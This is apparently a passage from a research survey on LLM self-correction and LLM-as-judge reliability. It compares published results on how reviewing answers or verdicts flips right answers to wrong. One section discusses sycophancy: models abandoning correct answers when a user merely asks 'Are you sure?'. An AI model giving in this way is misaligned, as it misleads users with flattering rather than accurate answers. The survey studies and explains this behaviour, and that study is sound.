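Finding a cause of bias also doesn't necessarily explain wrong verdicts. Deleting the pattern linked to length bias from the judges' activations removed their bias towards longer answers, but their agreement with the human labels stayed the same.

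A similar experiment could show whether reasoning displaces a right verdict. A researcher would take traces that went from right to wrong and copy activations from the point where the verdict was right into the end of the same trace. As a control, they would instead copy in activations from the same point in traces on unrelated items. If the first copy restored the right verdict much more often than the control did, the judge would have lost something it had been using earlier in its reasoning.

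## Is this the same failure as being unable to correct one's own answers?

It is only partly the same failure. Judges usually do worse after reviewing their own verdicts, as models often do after reviewing their own answers to questions. But many changes from a correct verdict to a wrong one happen while a judge is reasoning about an item for the first time, with no earlier verdict to review. In the studies that count changes in both directions, this first reasoning usually corrects more verdicts than it spoils.

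### Gains that depended on the answer key

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising and rewriting them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether this still worked when the model received no new information from outside, a setting they called intrinsic self-correction. The model first answered a question. A second prompt told it to review the answer and find problems with it, and a third asked for a better answer based on those problems. The researchers allowed up to two rounds of review.

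In two of the earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. The model could only gain, because it never had the chance to revise a right answer. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the answer key and then took the key away:

| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds, stopping when right | Two rounds, no answer key |
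|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Without the answer key, every gain turned into a loss. Even the gains with the answer key are weak evidence that a model can correct itself. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that was told it was wrong and guessed among the remaining options would fix half of its errors in two rounds. Guessing this way would have brought GPT-3.5 to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the answer key.

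The evidence is stronger for some of these losses than for others. On GSM8K, in the experiment that Reitich later analysed, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 178 after the second round. Chance would not normally produce so large a drop. GPT-4 started with 9 wrong answers and ended with 22, so it fixed at most 9 and spoiled at most 22, and even then McNemar's statistic is 169/31, or 5.5. GPT-3.5 changed its answer a quarter of the time on GSM8K, but its total of right answers fell by only about 16 out of 1,319. Huang and colleagues report that it spoiled more answers than it fixed, but a difference this small may be due to chance.

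There is no such doubt about the drop on CommonsenseQA. After one round of review, GPT-3.5 scored 38.1%, so it must have replaced about half of its right answers with wrong ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the dataset's wrong options often look somewhat relevant, and that a prompt telling the model to find problems may push it towards one of them. GPT-4 changed its answers less often. Llama-2, an older open model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K, and its score also fell far with two other review prompts.

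Their other tests undermined two more claims of self-correction. One method has several copies of a model debate their answers. On GSM8K, one round of debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.2%, which was better than a single answer (76.7%) but worse than a majority vote over six responses (85.3%), the same number the debate used. The other claim involved a writing task in which the text had to include every word on a list. The first prompt hadn't made this clear, but the review prompt had asked about missing words. Once the first prompt stated the requirement, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, and review lowered this to 75.1%.

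Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is right. A model that reviews its own answer is therefore acting as a judge without a reference answer.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) divided self-correction into finding a mistake and correcting it. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces from Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For each trace, human annotators or a program marked the first mistake, if there was one. The annotators had no special expertise, yet they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

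The models did much worse. Their task was to name the first faulty step or say that there was none. GPT-4 had the best result, 52.9%, when it gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on each step. When it wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, its accuracy rose from 65% to 91% on the swapped objects but fell from 68% to 10% on logic puzzles. On traces without mistakes, models generally did worse as the checking became more elaborate. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every additional check is another chance to object to something sound, which is also a likely reason step-by-step judges reject good solutions.

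To test the repair separately, they told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was. The model then wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. As a control, they had it rewrite a step chosen at random:

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
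| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

Knowing where the mistake was roughly doubled the repairs on most tasks. Some of these repairs came from luck, because rewriting a random step also fixed many answers. The figures for right answers are rough, since four of the tasks had only 45 traces with a right answer.

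Even when a model repairs mistakes well, its overall accuracy can fall. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% on the swapped objects task would rise to 68.6%, but one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. In practice, the model isn't told where its mistake is, so Tyen and colleagues trained a small model to find it, using examples from the other tasks. The small model did this better than a much larger one on four of the five tasks, but it never reached the 60 to 70% accuracy at which, by their estimate, repairs begin to do more good than harm on most tasks.

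### The reply: ask neutrally and remove the randomness

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that the prompts in the 2023 experiments caused much of the damage, because telling a model to "find problems" implies that there are some. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers "field" when asked where one finds a snake in tall grass. When told to find problems, it notes that snakes also live elsewhere and switches to "tropical forest", but it keeps "field" when asked to verify whether it has given the most appropriate answer.

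They also set the temperature to 0, because a random choice between "my answer is right" and "my answer is wrong" can overturn an answer the model would normally keep. They compared three pairs of review prompts. One was the original. Another asked the model whether its answer was correct or incorrect, and the third avoided both words. These are their average accuracies:

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
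|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

The wording of the review prompt accounts for most of the harm. Neutral review gains 0.6 to 1.1 points, which is only modest evidence that models can correct themselves. For strong models, the two papers disagree only about whether a neutral review gains or loses about half a point. In one of the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo ran at temperature 0 with a prompt that only asked it to verify its answer and explain. After two rounds, it got one fewer question right out of 200 on each of two collections.

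Temperature explains less, because Llama-2 also ran at temperature 0 in the 2023 tests and its accuracy still fell sharply. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4's self-correction barely depended on temperature.

Some of the larger gains may not be corrections in the ordinary sense. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K after a neutral review, but its first score was below the 85.2% that the 3-billion-parameter version got on its first answers. The low first score probably had a cause other than weak maths, such as answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read, which a second attempt would fix.

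Another of their experiments is directly relevant to judges. GPT-3.5 scored 75.4% on CommonsenseQA when it answered with no written reasoning. A review in which it reasoned first and then decided raised this to 75.9%, the same score it got when asked to reason from the start, so the review helped no more than ordinary reasoning. When the model instead decided first and justified the decision afterwards, its accuracy fell to 74.8%. These differences amount to about seven questions out of 1,221, so they illustrate the idea but are only weak evidence for it.

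### Newer models fix more, but start higher

CorrectBench, a benchmark Tie and colleagues released in October 2025, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard question sets. With a method called CoVe, the model checks its answer by writing and answering its own verification questions. This fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong. The break-even formula gives 0.408/0.483, so CoVe should help a model that starts below about 84% accuracy and hurt one that starts above it.

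A second method, RARR, looks for outside evidence before revising. It fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, which moves the turning point to about 91%. The benchmark also lists Claude's accuracy before any correction, so one can estimate what each method should have done on each question set:

| Questions | Accuracy before | CoVe: fixed, spoiled | CoVe: expected change | RARR: fixed, spoiled | RARR: expected change |
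|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6%, 8.1% | +18.8 points | 30.7%, 5.5% | +19.0 points |
| AQUA | 81.3% | 36.0%, 8.0% | +0.2 points | 49.3%, 4.3% | +5.7 points |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1%, 6.7% | +0.2 points | 51.3%, 4.5% | +2.0 points |

CoVe fixed more than a third of the wrong answers on AQUA and more than half on HotpotQA, yet it should have left accuracy almost unchanged on both. The large gain on GPQA may come partly from repairing a poor first prompt. GPQA questions normally have four options, but the models in the benchmark averaged only 18.6% before correction, which is worse than guessing.

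Models trained to reason gained little from any of the added methods. Tie and colleagues suggest that such a model has already checked its work by the time it answers. DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, started with the highest or second-highest accuracy on most of the question sets, and its accuracy changed little from there.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (July 2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave five models and a group of non-expert annotators the same tasks twice, the second time with an earlier answer to agree or disagree with. On a four-choice maths task, the annotators' average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. The models' accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points, and most fell slightly. Accuracy also fell for two newer models, from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2.

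In the other main task, which resembles the work of a judge that gives scores, the models read film reviews and estimated the rating from 1 to 10 that each reviewer had given. On the second attempt, all five models' estimates moved further from the true ratings, while the annotators' estimates moved closer. When a more neutral prompt asked for a change only if the model could point to a specific error, the models revised far less and the damage was smaller, but it did not disappear.

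Tao and colleagues also ran a control that many self-correction studies lack. They had each model answer again ten times without seeing its earlier answer. On the maths task, revising was no better than answering again for any of the five models, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was about two points worse. They write that revision never produced a significant gain over answering again, but their table lists one, a rise from 53.0% to 54.8% for Claude on a set of questions about the order of events.

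They explain the failures with information theory. A model gets no new information about the correct answer by rereading its own, so they argue that its uncertainty can't fall. That would be true of a reasoner with unlimited computing power, but a model that hasn't yet done a long multiplication can get closer to the product by doing it. Reasoning traces also contain no outside information, yet they greatly improve accuracy. The lack of new information makes self-correction harder but not impossible.

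### A fresh conversation or a different reviewer

A model might fail to correct itself because its earlier reasoning is still in its context. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a mixture of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, which the reviewer had to list.

Claude's F1 score was 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the conversation where it had written it, and 28.6% in a fresh conversation. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Only a repeated review in the original conversation, which scored 21.7%, was significantly worse than a fresh review. In Song's earlier work, a second round produced 62% more false alarms without finding more errors.

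The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation, because the fresh reviewer saw only the work, while the reviewer in the original conversation also had the request that led to it. A program matched the reviewers' comments with the planted errors, and it may have undercounted the errors caught by reviews in English because the error descriptions were in Korean. Song also couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against its raw output. The errors were planted rather than made by Claude while reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model defends its own mistakes.

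One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

### Judges that review their own verdicts

The closest link between the two fields is Biskupski and Kleber's *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (March 2026), in which models judged whether texts were harmful, illegal, factually correct and so on, across 534 items. In a second round, six of the models each received the original task and their own full first judgment, and had to confirm or replace their verdict. Biskupski and Kleber tried this with three versions of the first prompt, always at temperature 0.

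Nearly all the results got worse. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, dropped the most. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost only 0.01 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1. Losses that small may be noise, because even unchanged judges were only 95.5 to 100% consistent over five runs. F1 also doesn't measure how many correct verdicts became wrong.

GPT-4o had little room to improve, since its best F1 score in a single round was 0.96. For review to raise its accuracy, a judge that is 96% accurate would have to correct wrong verdicts at more than 24 times the rate at which it changes right ones to wrong. Even a fairly good reviewer could therefore lose a little accuracy at that level.

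The review prompt offered a balanced choice between "correct" and "not_correct", but it also included an instruction to look for errors. Liu and colleagues found that even a balanced choice of this kind lowers accuracy in most models. A more neutral prompt might have done less harm. The prompt attributed the first judgment to a judge, without saying that it was the model's own, so the losses can't have come from the model staying consistent with an earlier conversation.

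Biskupski and Kleber also tried putting the review into a single response. One of their prompts told the judge to write its own answer to the question, compare it with the one it was judging, and check its evaluation for errors before giving a verdict. The results were generally worse and less consistent than with two simpler prompts that asked for a brief explanation before the verdict. Of the tests in these studies, this comes closest to telling a judge to doubt itself within one trace, but the prompt also made the judge solve the question, which can itself cause errors.

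Bringing in other judges to provide the criticism didn't help in the debates that Laddha and colleagues ran. These ran for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if the three judges still disagreed. No debate beat its strongest member judging alone:

| Debate | Accuracy after debate | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | 87.81% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | 87.61% |
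| Best mixed group | 84.52% | 87.81% |

Laddha and colleagues suspect that a two-option verdict gives judges little substance to discuss, so a confident judge that is wrong can persuade a correct one to change its verdict. They limit their conclusion to this form of debate and to correct-or-incorrect verdicts. All the judges could also see the reference answer from the start, so they had little new information to share. Voting without discussion did no harm, but the best group of three scored only 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

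### What outside information changes

External feedback, meaning information the model didn't produce itself, can help at either stage of a correction. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, and the error message often shows where. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which models repaired code after seeing what happened when it ran, and others in which models used search engines and calculators to help check their answers.

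CorrectBench tests this fairly directly by running Reflexion with and without outside tools. Averaged over several models, accuracy on GSM8K was 86.5% before correction, 67.6% after Reflexion without tools and 89.9% after Reflexion with them. On HotpotQA the figures were 80.8%, 69.5% and 88.0%. However, Reflexion was designed for use with tools, so it may be unusually weak without them.

Tao and colleagues told each model only whether its answer to the maths task was right. Models told they were right kept their answer at least 97% of the time, but models told they were wrong often failed to correct the error. DeepSeek-R1 then found the right answer 41.3% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, while guessing among the other three options would have given 33.3%. Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large did worse than guessing, at about 17%, perhaps because they often repeated the answer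 they had just been told was wrong.

This qualifies Tyen and colleagues' claim that models can correct their mistakes once someone finds them. Knowing which step is wrong helps much more than knowing only that the answer is wrong.

A judge choosing between two verdicts doesn't have this second problem, because ruling out "correct" leaves "incorrect". It only has to recognise when its verdict is wrong, which the self-correction studies found models are bad at.

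A reference answer is external information too, but it matters when the judge receives it. The judges that lost accuracy on maths already had the reference when they gave their quick verdicts, so further reasoning could only go over the same material. A test result that arrives after the first verdict can provide information the judge didn't have.

### Giving in to a user

A model may also drop a correct answer because someone challenges it. In the FlipFlop experiment, published in 2023, a model classified an item, and a simulated user then challenged the answer with a question such as "Are you sure?" Models often changed their answers, and accuracy fell.

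When a model abandons a correct answer because a user objects without giving a reason, researchers usually treat it as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The objection suggests that the user thinks the answer is wrong, and training on human approval may have taught the model to go along with that. The fix would be for the model to keep its answer unless the user gives a reason. That wouldn't help a judge that raises an objection itself in the middle of its reasoning trace, since no user is pressuring it.

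The instruction "Find problems with your answer" implies that the answer is wrong, and in a debate other judges explicitly object. Losses in those settings may therefore reflect both a failure to recognise errors and a readiness to give in. The neutral prompts test self-correction more fairly because they remove most of the implied criticism.

### One failure or several?

The main reason to think these are the same failure is that the two tasks are similar. A model revising its answer and a judge rechecking its verdict both have to tell right from wrong without outside help. Both can also respond badly to instructions that encourage doubt, as GPT-4-Turbo did when told to "find problems" and Phi-4-mini did when given the strict persona and reasoning at length. The traces can also look alike, with the model reaching a right answer and then reporting a mistake it didn't make.

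Revising a verdict and revising one's own answer both tend to help when accuracy starts low and hurt when it starts high. This similarity is weaker evidence that the two failures are the same, because fixed rates of changing wrong answers to right and right answers to wrong would produce it whatever the cause.

However, many of the reversals counted earlier involve no revision. In the counts by Jayarao and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, the reasoning judge never received the quick verdict, so it can't have failed to correct it.

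The first round of reasoning also differs from a review because a judge that has given only a one-word verdict hasn't yet worked through the item, whereas a model reviewing its own written solution usually has. This would explain why judges gain so much on maths and code when they start to reason, while newer models gain next to nothing from a second look at finished work. The experiment in which GPT-3.5's review merely made up for missing reasoning also fits this explanation.

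Training makes a difference too. Developers reward reasoning models for reaching right final answers after long traces, so a habit of rechecking survives training only if it doesn't turn too many right answers wrong. The models in the 2023 studies weren't trained this way on when to keep an answer. The judge that Zhu and colleagues trained to reconsider its first verdict learned to revise usefully without external feedback, at least on questions like those it trained on.

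The answer therefore depends on how the reversal happened. If a judge is asked to review a finished verdict and changes it from right to wrong, that is the self-correction failure in a new setting, and the study by Biskupski and Kleber is a direct example. A disagreement between two separate runs is not the same failure. The uncertain case is a judge that reaches a well-supported verdict partway through its trace, doubts it unprompted and ends up wrong. This looks like failed self-correction without the request, and it may have the same cause. But nearly all the self-correction experiments used a separate prompt, and much of the harm they found came from the wording of that prompt, so their failure rates can't be applied to a judge that reconsiders unprompted.
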